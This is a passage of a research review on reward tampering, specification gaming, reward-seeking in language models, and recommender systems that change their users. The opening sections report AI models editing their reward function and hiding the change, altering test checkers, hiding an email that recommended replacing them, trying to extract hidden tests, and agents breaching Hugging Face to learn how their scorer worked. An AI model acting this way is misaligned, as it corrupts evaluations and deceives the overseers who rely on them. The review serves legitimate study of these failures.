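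The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model, trained to be helpful but not on the series of tasks, never tried to edit its reward function in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tried about 137 times.

Denison and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour. Training the model to be harmless, using a reward model of the kind described earlier, made no significant difference. Training it not to flatter reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it.

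The researchers made tampering easier to produce by deliberately rewarding dishonesty, telling the model that it was in training, and giving it a private space in which to plan. Anthropic made no claim about how models of the time would behave in realistic conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the evidence, rates the experiment as a weak positive signal for the same reasons. The large gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance, and the experiment shows that a habit of gaming can spread from one task to another, but it provides much less evidence about how often ordinary training would produce that habit.

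### Models that game or alter their tests

More recent experiments examine where the cheating comes from. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that required combining a set of numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the program that checks the answer, and it earns the reward if the check passes. The researchers separately verified whether each answer solved the original puzzle, but did not use the results in training.

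Of eight openly available models trained by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle. Before another round of reinforcement learning, the researchers had models that had not cheated imitate about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. All the solutions had passed the check, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of them. Immediately after this stage, the models hardly cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, several started cheating within 100 steps, including Qwen2.5-7B, which ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat.

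The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B altered the checking program, as the solutions it had imitated did. A smaller model that had discovered cheating during reinforcement learning changed the puzzle to one it could solve. When Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000, three small models began to cheat sooner.

It is debatable how often real systems offer such an opening. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which models rewrote their own test function during training, but cautions that production systems don't typically give a model write access to whatever evaluates it. Restricting the model's permissions would usually be simpler than the solution the paper studies. Khalifa and colleagues cite reports of the same kind of manipulation in training environments that AI companies used.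 Both can be true, since some companies may have used a setup that is unusual in general.

A model can also game its evaluation without access to code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one of these five, a model playing a salesperson short of a quota can record sales that don't count. In another, a model playing a clerk whose instructions for one task are missing can invent an answer in the right format. The programming settings include problems with an incorrect test, which the model can pass only by writing incorrect code.

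In two of the settings, people's opinions determine how the model is judged. A customer service bot is instructed to end every conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link with an angry customer than with a friendly one. An email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing it with a better assistant. The researchers compared how often it hid that message with how often it hid a similar one about another product. The first behaviour selects who gives feedback, and the second withholds information that might lower the user's opinion of the assistant, though neither changes anyone's tastes. Of the eight settings, these two come closest to tampering with the inputs to a reward.

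Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all the leading models they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. These models date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason through problems. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. Across all pairs, the average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, possibly because so much of this training uses programming problems.

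Giving models more room to reason raised the rate of gaming slightly. All six models in that comparison gamed more at high effort than at low, although for three the difference was within the margin of error. Telling a model not to use a specific trick reduced gaming in most models. It nearly eliminated false sales but did much less for the problems with an incorrect test. Developers can forbid only the tricks they know about, so the benefit is likely to be smaller in practice.

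*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises several company documents that describe similar behaviour in newer systems. Anthropic found that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to suit. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic also documented a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then tried to make its result look less suspicious.

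METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract information about hidden tests. The model's cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in that type of evaluation. METR also reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

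### Whether a trained agent pursues reward

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, argues that training on reward doesn't generally produce an agent that seeks it. Reward strengthens whatever in the agent led up to it. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training. But it has never earned reward by thinking about the button, so its training has given it no reason to press the button.

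Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it need not produce agents that aim for it. He compares this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly pursue other things. Training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches a red bin, training favours reaching the bin, and reaching red objects, as much as getting reward. An intelligent robot that had come to care about tidiness might even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button instead.

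Some theorems guarantee that an agent will find the policy with the highest reward, but they generally assume that it explores everything. Turner compares this to a guarantee that a person will become addicted to a drug available on the other side of the world. Someone who never tries the drug will never learn how rewarding it is.

Turner limits the argument mainly to methods that adjust a policy directly after each reward and don't use a model of the world to plan ahead. The writer Gwern still disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms (recorded in the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*). A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is built to pursue reward, and the gridworld agents work this way. Everitt and colleagues' analysis of what such an agent would gain by tampering can therefore be right even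 if a model trained by the methods Turner has in mind would never consider tampering.

The puzzle experiment supports Turner's account of how reward works. Most models never tried altering the test, so training had no tampering to strengthen, and they learned arithmetic. Once 1.2% of their examples showed cheating, some of the same models learned to cheat almost every time. Denison's result also fits, since the model left its reward alone in more than 99.8% of trials. But these results don't make tampering unlikely, because a model that has tampered once, by accident or imitation, can learn to do it regularly without having any interest in reward. Turner recognises this danger and suggests keeping the button away from an agent until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

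Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested more directly whether models care about what a grader rewards. A model that serves its developers and one that serves the grader act alike whenever the two agree, so watching behaviour isn't enough to tell them apart. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and the developers. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For a second copy, they reversed the two preferences. The documents always made the preferences conflict, because a copy that learned only what the grader rewarded might assume that its developers wanted the same thing.

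Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish it. The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. The gap also grew between early and late versions in a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports.

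The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader favored completion changed little. Learning that the grader favored honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises.

Breaking the promise also completed the task, so this test cannot separate an interest in reward from an interest in completing the task. The researchers' tests of programming style separate the two better, because a choice such as single or double quotation marks does not affect how a program runs. During training, the models moved towards whichever style they believed the grader preferred, against the stated wishes of users or of OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little between early and late training. The trend was clear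 in two of the four main sets of programming tasks and mixed in the others.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They also compared ordinary models with versions that another group had trained to cheat on tests. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted one style choice by 33 percentage points before that training and by 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

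These results count against the strongest form of Turner's claim, although he said he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it can reason about reward from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. Turner also defines a reward optimiser narrowly, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their o3 versions did seek reward in this sense, but the experiments gave them no chance to take over the grader.

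The findings apply to programming tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on the setting. A model might reason about graders while writing code, where its training made the scoring obvious, but in an ordinary chat rely on rules of thumb for satisfying the user.

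## Simulated recommender systems that change their users

The gridworld agent gained reward by changing the rule that scored it. A recommender system rewarded for clicks can gain reward without changing its rule, by showing people posts that make them click more often later. Testing for this on real people raises ethical problems, so researchers have looked for it in simulations, where they specify how the simulated users respond.

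### Recommendation as reinforcement learning

A simple recommender predicts which item a user will click next and shows that item. One trained by reinforcement learning can also account for how that item affects later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the usual set-up. The state is a record of recent behaviour, such as a user's clicks in each news category over the past hour, six hours and day. The action is the item or bundle of items shown, and the reward is a measure of engagement such as a click or a like. They report that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to adopt such systems.

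A user's clicks don't fully reveal their interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. A model of the problem therefore needs an extra variable for the user's interests. Because what people read can change those interests, posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's later interests, as with the click-driven recommender described earlier.

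Because recommendations can affect a user's later interests, the recommender can gain by changing the user, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. Tampering is learnable if the recommender could raise its expected reward by influencing the user's hidden interests. A trained recommender exploits it if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests. Researchers can build that world in a simulation but not for a real platform.

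### A recommender that provoked its users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed of 30 political posts to find out whether a standard algorithm would exploit user tampering. For each post, the recommender chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns one point if the user clicks. The simulation has five kinds of user, each with a starting probability of clicking on each source.

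| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

These numbers change according to a single rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. In the same way, seeing a left-wing post changes a right-wing user's probability of clicking on right-wing posts. Other posts have no effect, and the centrist user's probabilities never change.

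A rough calculation shows why provocation pays. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the recommender already knows that it has a strong-left user. Thirty left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts would instead raise the chance of a left-wing click from 40% to the ceiling, and the remaining 23 posts could all be left-wing:

$$7 \times 0.1 + 23 \times 0.75 = 17.95$$

The second plan is behind at first and catches up after 13 posts, so optimising a recommender one post at a time would not favour starting it.

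Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning, which builds a table of estimated values for each action in each state. The state recorded how many posts from each source the user had seen and clicked on. Industrial systems mostly use a neural network instead of a table, but the table version provably converges on the best policy given enough training. A neural network might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering brought more reward, so a harmless result would not have shown which policy was better rewarded.

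The recommender was not given the user's identity, and it learned a policy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the feed on centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks on these revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely click on. It devoted most of the second half to left-wing posts. With right-wing users it did the reverse, and it mostly showed the centrist user centrist posts from the start. The same phases appeared with four users who were not part of its training. The recommender provoked left-wing and right-wing users with posts from the opposing side but did not provoke the centrist user, whom such posts could not affect, so the provocation is hard to explain as an accident of training.

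The size of the effect is less clear, because Kasirzadeh and Evans plotted the recommender's choices and its accumulated clicks but not how far each user's interests moved. The ceiling allows a strong partisan to go from 40% to 75% at most. Kasirzadeh and Evans also treat interests, opinions and beliefs as interchangeable, although a polarised user in their model only clicks more often on posts from their own side. Such a user might hold the same views as before and feel more strongly about reading posts that express them.

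Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a simple baseline, which picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever had earned the most clicks per post. The baseline collected about as much reward. They find this worrying because the recommender kept converging on provocation over several rounds of retraining, even though a much less manipulative policy was almost as good. But about three of the baseline's ten random posts come from the side the user opposes, so the baseline polarises users too, as they partly acknowledge. It would be better to compare the recommender with the one in their own definition, which is the same algorithm trained on users whose interests stay fixed.

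### Changing the user while the reward function stays fixed

A click in this simulation is always worth one point. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore argue that user tampering is not reward tampering in the strict sense of changing the reward function. They suggest calling it "transition tampering", because the user's interests affect how the world moves from one state to the next, which reinforcement learning calls the transition function. User tampering still counts as reward tampering under the broader definition, which includes influencing the people whose responses produce the reward.

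The distinction affects which remedies work. Everitt and colleagues proposed several designs for agents that would have no reason to change their reward function. Three of these, including direct and counterfactual learning, require that the hidden settings of the reward function affect the world only through the evidence they provide about the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender cannot meet this condition if the hidden settings are the user's interests, because those interests determine the next click, which becomes part of the state. If designers removed clicks from the state, the algorithm could no longer connect its recommendations with their results, and there would be little point in using reinforcement learning.

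The design that ignores future changes to its objective does not need this condition. Applied to a feed, it would model the user's interests at the start and reward each recommendation for the clicks that this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. Provoking a left-wing user would not increase the reward, because the model would still predict a 40% chance of a click on a left-wing post. However, the model would also miss changes in the user's interests that have nothing to do with the feed. If a user took up politics after joining a campaign, the recommender would keep showing few political posts. To update the model safely, designers would have to separate changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway. Penalties on induced changes in preference need the same separation.

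Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest instead using one model, trained without reinforcement learning, to represent the user's interests, and separate models trained by reinforcement learning to represent other parties, such as the writers of the posts. They did not test this design. Whether it would work probably depends on what the other models are rewarded for, since a writer whose income comes from clicks also benefits when readers become more partisan.

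### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

The provocative recommender's designers gave it a discount factor of 0.999, so it was rewarded for later clicks as well as immediate ones. Many recommenders only predict the next click, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that even these can benefit from changing their users, depending on how they are trained.

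Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's own behaviour changes its input data. A collision alarm causes this shift when drivers heed it and crash less often, as its designers intend. A news recommender can cause it by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, or by changing what the remaining readers like. Either change could improve the recommender's accuracy without making it better at predicting the original readers' clicks.

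Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present from one that is revealed to the algorithm. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It stays hidden if the algorithm would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited training, for example because the algorithm never connects an action with its later results. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer hiding the incentive to change people to rewarding a system for keeping them as they are, since people should be free to change their minds when they meet good arguments.

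Two small tests check whether a training method keeps an incentive hidden. In the first, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is exactly zero in the next round, and guessing zero for it then produces no error. The high guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduces the error in the next.

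The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +½ | 0 |

Defecting adds half a point now and takes a point from the next round. An agent that always defects averages −½, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating represents investing in the future, as when a recommender gives up a click today to have an easier user tomorrow. An agent that optimises only the current round should defect, so an agent passes the test by defecting.

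Ordinary training methods with a horizon of one step passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning a learning system. It trains many copies in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward and the one-step horizon stayed the same, but many agents learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more common when populations were large and replacements were frequent.

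Krueger and colleagues identified two reasons why population-based training can lead to cooperation. First, selection between copies can work over a longer period than the training of each copy. When they replaced population-based training with a method that optimised total reward over the whole interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. Second, an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round as well, so it tends to have a high score when agents are replaced. A defector gains half a point once, but it and its copies soon score −½ while the cooperators score 0.

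The second mechanism can also work without a population. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with no weight on future rewards, and 10 of 30 agents ended up cooperating most of the time. Such an agent usually repeats its last move, so its estimates mix the value of cooperating now with the benefit of having cooperated before. The researchers had to start the agents in a cooperative state with an invented memory of a bad defection, because otherwise every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that a one-step horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

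They also built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers interested in the top article become more likely to return, and every reader becomes more interested in the type of article at the top. The recommender learns only to predict which article the reader will choose. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps a single type usually dominated the site. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Less accurate ones changed their readers less with population-based training than without it.

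Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. This method runs many copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step, so that the next learner to arrive gets the benefit of an investment. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to near its original level, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented the failures in Q-learning. On the news site, it made no significant difference to how much readers changed. By then the readers in different copies had diverged, and a policy that suited one group might not suit another. Real groups of users differ from the start, so the same problem would probably arise on a real platform.

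### The rule by which simulated users change

In both studies, the researchers wrote the rule that determines how users change. Krueger and colleagues stress that their simulated readers' interests shift "by construction", and that the experiment tests only whether a training method increases the shift. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their rule as greatly simplified, and based it on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

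The simulations show that when users follow such a rule, an ordinary algorithm can find and use it from clicks alone, with no built-in information that users have opinions. They don't show whether real people follow the rule, or whether a recommender could detect it among millions of users who also change for reasons unrelated to their feeds. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that their study contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real system, and they call for longer feeds, more complex simulated users and tests with neural networks.

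The choice of rule also affects what tampering looks like. If opposing views provoke people, the recommender has to show users posts they dislike, which makes the tampering visible in the middle phase. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, people grow fonder of whatever they see, so a recommender can get clicks by showing readers what they already like and strengthen that liking at the same time. It might make the same recommendations if readers' interests were fixed. If so, it would not be exploiting user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition, even though its readers had changed.

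Under a third rule, from Sparr's master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), users' political opinions can move either towards or away from what they read. Sparr rewarded some of his recommenders for shifting simulated users' opinions, including one meant to polarise users and one meant to do the opposite. He chose manipulation as the goal, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned it while being trained to maximise clicks. Sparr does not claim that such steering already happens, or that current models of users are good enough for it.

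### Language models as users

Several groups have used language models to simulate the users, so they don't need a formula that turns each post into a change of opinion. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, give each simulated user one of 11 positions on a topic and a level of stubbornness. One user writes a post, and the language model generates each reader's position after reading it. An aggressive post can therefore have a different effect from a neutral one that takes the same position, whereas all right-wing posts in Kasirzadeh and Evans's feed are alike.

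The researchers compared a network without recommendations with networks where an algorithm either suggested new connections or showed posts to additional people. They measured polarisation as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, and extremity as the average distance from zero. Both were higher on average with recommendations, by up to 0.12. This supports the idea that recommendations can polarise users without a hand-written rule to polarise them. But the algorithms chose people by fixed measures of similarity and received no reward, so they could not have learned to polarise anyone.

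Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, studied recommenders that learn from shoppers' choices, unlike the fixed algorithms. They simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games, starting from real Amazon purchase histories. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper chose one item from a list, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices. From time to time, the language model reviewed each shopper's history and rewrote the description of their tastes, keeping the original as an anchor. Repeated retraining narrowed what shoppers saw. This effect was generally weaker with recommenders that generate a code for the next item than with older ones that score every item separately, and larger generative models kept more niche products in circulation.

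Like the earlier simulations, these results show that a feedback loop can change what people see and, in the political case, what they think. They don't test Kasirzadeh and Evans's main finding, because neither study trains a recommender to maximise engagement over a long horizon. Yang and colleagues measure the range of products on offer, which can shrink even if the recommender gains nothing from changing the shopper. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) also studies narrowing, on a simulated video platform, and tests ways to reduce it. A later paper, *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), describes earlier attempts to simulate the effect with language models as "limited in depth".

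Using language models to simulate users also introduces assumptions that are harder to inspect than a formula. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of 175,000 AI agents on the online forum Moltbook, notes that such agents typically keep no memory between sessions and that it is unclear whether they develop lasting preferences as people do. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a trait often given to simulated users, meant to control only how long they browse, also altered their preferences and distorted measures of satisfaction. A recommender trained on such users could learn to exploit a quirk of the language model that humans do not share.

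## Social media and video feeds in use

The simulated recommenders provoked users or narrowed their preferences under rules that researchers had written. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed that real feeds already change real people. He argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing users' preferences to make users more predictable, because it can then show them items they are likely to click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. The consequences he listed included the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

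The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes this passage and asks what supports it. Its author accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones do. Making people more predictable is hard, and any gain might be lost in random variation or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

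For Russell's claim to hold, the objective must reward changing users, the algorithm must be able to find changes that the objective rewards, and users must change as a result.

### What the objectives count

Many feeds predict how a user will react to each post and sort the posts by those predictions. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A model studies the user's past likes, replies, time spent, blocks and mutes, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of the predicted probabilities of different reactions:

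$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{reaction } i)$$

Suppose a ranking formula gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.3, and ranks above a post with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, which scores 0.2. The formula has no term for the user's later behaviour, so the first post scores no higher if it makes the user angrier and more active for a month.

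The weights in a ranking formula still affect what people see. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University that studies social media and politics, reported that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply that drew a response from the post's author 75 times the weight of a retweet. Such a formula favours posts that start arguments, whether or not those arguments change users.

YouTube has used reinforcement learning to look beyond a user's next reaction. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a production system that Google trained this way to choose among millions of videos. Training credited each recommendation with the rewards of the following 4 to 10 hours, and gave no reward for recommended videos that the user did not click. The system was one of many that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations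 and decided what users saw.

A later YouTube system does the ranking itself. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, reported its launch on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and on Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief clips. The system estimates the "lift" of each video, which is how much more reward YouTube can expect in future if the user clicks on it than if the user leaves the page. It then sorts videos by

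$$\frac{P(\text{click})}{P(\text{click}) + P(\text{leave})} \times \text{lift}$$

A video with a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance that the user leaves and a lift of 2 scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) × 2 = 1.6. A video with a 10% chance of each and a lift of 4 scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) × 4 = 2, so it ranks higher, although half as many people would click on it. The reward measures satisfaction with the videos watched and includes rewards from later visits to other YouTube pages. Google trains the system on records of the past few days, so the system gets no direct reward for changes whose benefits take months to appear.

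*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook began using a learned policy to decide whether to send certain notifications. The company had previously predicted whether a person would click on a notification and whether it would lead to a meaningful interaction, but those predictions missed effects that appeared long after the decision to send. The new policy is rewarded for later activity on Facebook and penalised for every notification. It sends one only if the estimated long-term value of sending exceeds that of not sending by a large enough margin. For people who manage Facebook pages, the training data covered several weeks.

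This policy can only send or drop a message that other software has prepared. It therefore has little ability to change anyone's politics, but it might learn which people it can get to check Facebook more often.

Most companies that want long-term results seem to use an easier method: engineers look for early behaviour associated with later loyalty and reward the system for increasing it. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video platform that weighted likes, shares and viewing time by their statistical relation to future time in the app. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a push-notification system whose reward depends on what people do in the app after they open a notification, because training on clicks alone had produced clickbait.

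Pinterest's method for optimising long-term engagement is the best documented. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an occasional visitor was about to become a regular one. Among people active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% were active on three or more days in each of the next two. Following a chain of related images and saving some of them predicted this change, but skimming many topics did not once the researchers adjusted for how much each person saw. Pinterest now credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, and it has deployed the method in its home feed, search and notifications. Wang and colleagues say their evidence linking longer sessions to quicker return is observational.

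Netflix's *GenPage* (2026) gives a series watched in one night a higher reward than a film abandoned after ten minutes. Netflix tunes the scoring system through live tests to match long-term satisfaction. A second Netflix system, described in *GenRec* (2026), gives more weight in training to viewing that predicts good long-term outcomes. Netflix chose this over full reinforcement learning because it is easier to deploy and maintain.

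| System | What earns reward | How far ahead it counts |
|---|---|---|
| X's "For You" feed | Predicted reactions to a post | The next reaction |
| YouTube nominations (Chen and colleagues) | Clicks and other activity | 4–10 hours |
| YouTube ranking (Wu and colleagues) | Satisfaction with videos watched | Later visits, learned from a few days of records |
| Facebook notifications (Gauci and colleagues) | Activity, minus a penalty per message | Long-term value, with weeks of data for page managers |
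| Pinterest (Wang and colleagues) | Saves, downloads and screenshots | Mainly the rest of the session |
| Netflix home page (*GenPage*) | Viewing, scored as a sign of lasting satisfaction | Immediate viewing stands in for the long term |

The objectives at YouTube and Facebook therefore meet the first condition in principle. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that adding up engagement over time can make it worthwhile to change users, but none of these companies' papers measures whether changed users bring in more reward. X's formula offers no such reward for a single recommendation, so Russell's argument fits X less well than YouTube.

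A company's own decisions can also introduce a longer horizon. If engineers test several versions of a feed and keep the one whose users are most active after a month, they may select a version that changes people, even though each version only predicts the next click. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, populations learned to invest in the future through this kind of selection. Nobody has published a test of whether this happens on a real platform.

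### Whether an algorithm could find changes that pay

A longer horizon helps only if the training method can connect a recommendation to its later effects. At YouTube, Chen and colleagues had to train their recommender on records of how people responded to videos chosen by earlier recommenders. The rewards recorded after each video therefore also depended on what those earlier systems chose to show next.

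A full correction would reweight the records to reflect the new policy's later choices and the different states users would be in under that policy. Chen and colleagues left out both adjustments because they made the estimates too erratic. Suppose a provocative video reduces viewing at first and increases it overall only if partisan videos follow an hour later. If the old recommenders rarely showed that sequence, the training would give the provocative video little credit. The method could more easily learn to repeat a sequence that was already common. Because YouTube retrained the system continuously on fresh records, the gap between old and new policies could shrink over time.

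The newer ranking system removes some of this obstacle. Wu and colleagues train each version on around 1% of traffic, all served by that same version, so the later rewards reflect its own later recommendations. It could in theory learn a two-stage strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. But the network is small, with roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers, and its inputs are predictions of behaviour and facts about the user and the video, such as demographics and topic. It might learn that a certain topic leads to more viewing, with no sign of whether the topic changed people's tastes or just had more good videos to follow.

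Facebook's engineers built software that checks for something very close to Russell's mechanism, though for an unrelated purpose. Before anyone trains a policy, the software looks for a feature of the situation that the system's actions affect and that also predicts reward. If it finds none, the problem doesn't need long-horizon reinforcement learning, and a simpler method that estimates each action's immediate return is enough. A feature that passes the check could equally be a person's developing taste or the number of notifications they have received that day.

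The sceptical blog post's point about random variation is weaker for a large platform than for a small one. Chen and colleagues detected a 0.07% rise in viewing time after they began training on more varied recommendations, and a later change to the training method raised it by 0.85%. Wu and colleagues measured gains of 0.21% and 0.66% in long-term satisfaction from two successive versions of their ranking system. Companies can find small effects when they compare large groups of users. Tracing a return visit to one recommendation made last week is much harder, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason for not training directly on return visits.

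None of these gains shows that systems with a longer horizon succeeded by changing people. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the old and new versions had the same reward function, so the improvement came from better learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a cleaner comparison on YouTube between two systems with the same inputs and network structure, one maximising engagement over a period of days and the other maximising immediate reward. But the test measured engagement, and a system can raise engagement over several days without changing the user, for example by recommending the first episode of a series they would have loved anyway.

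### What people saw and how they felt

Field experiments test the third part of the claim, usually by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. Academics ran the largest ones with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. In one of them, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users and, for three months, gave some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023).

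On Facebook, the chronological feed contained about 15% more political content and over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources than the usual algorithmic feed, but almost 50% less uncivil content. People also spent much less time on both platforms when their feeds were chronological. The usual algorithm therefore held people's attention longer and showed them more incivility, but it also filtered out some unreliable sources.

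In early 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological feed for about 800 users, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Of the political tweets selected by the algorithm, 62% expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed. Users said the selected political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer these tweets to the chronological ones. This suggests that the feed was not simply giving people the political content they wanted, but the study did not follow users to see whether their preferences changed.

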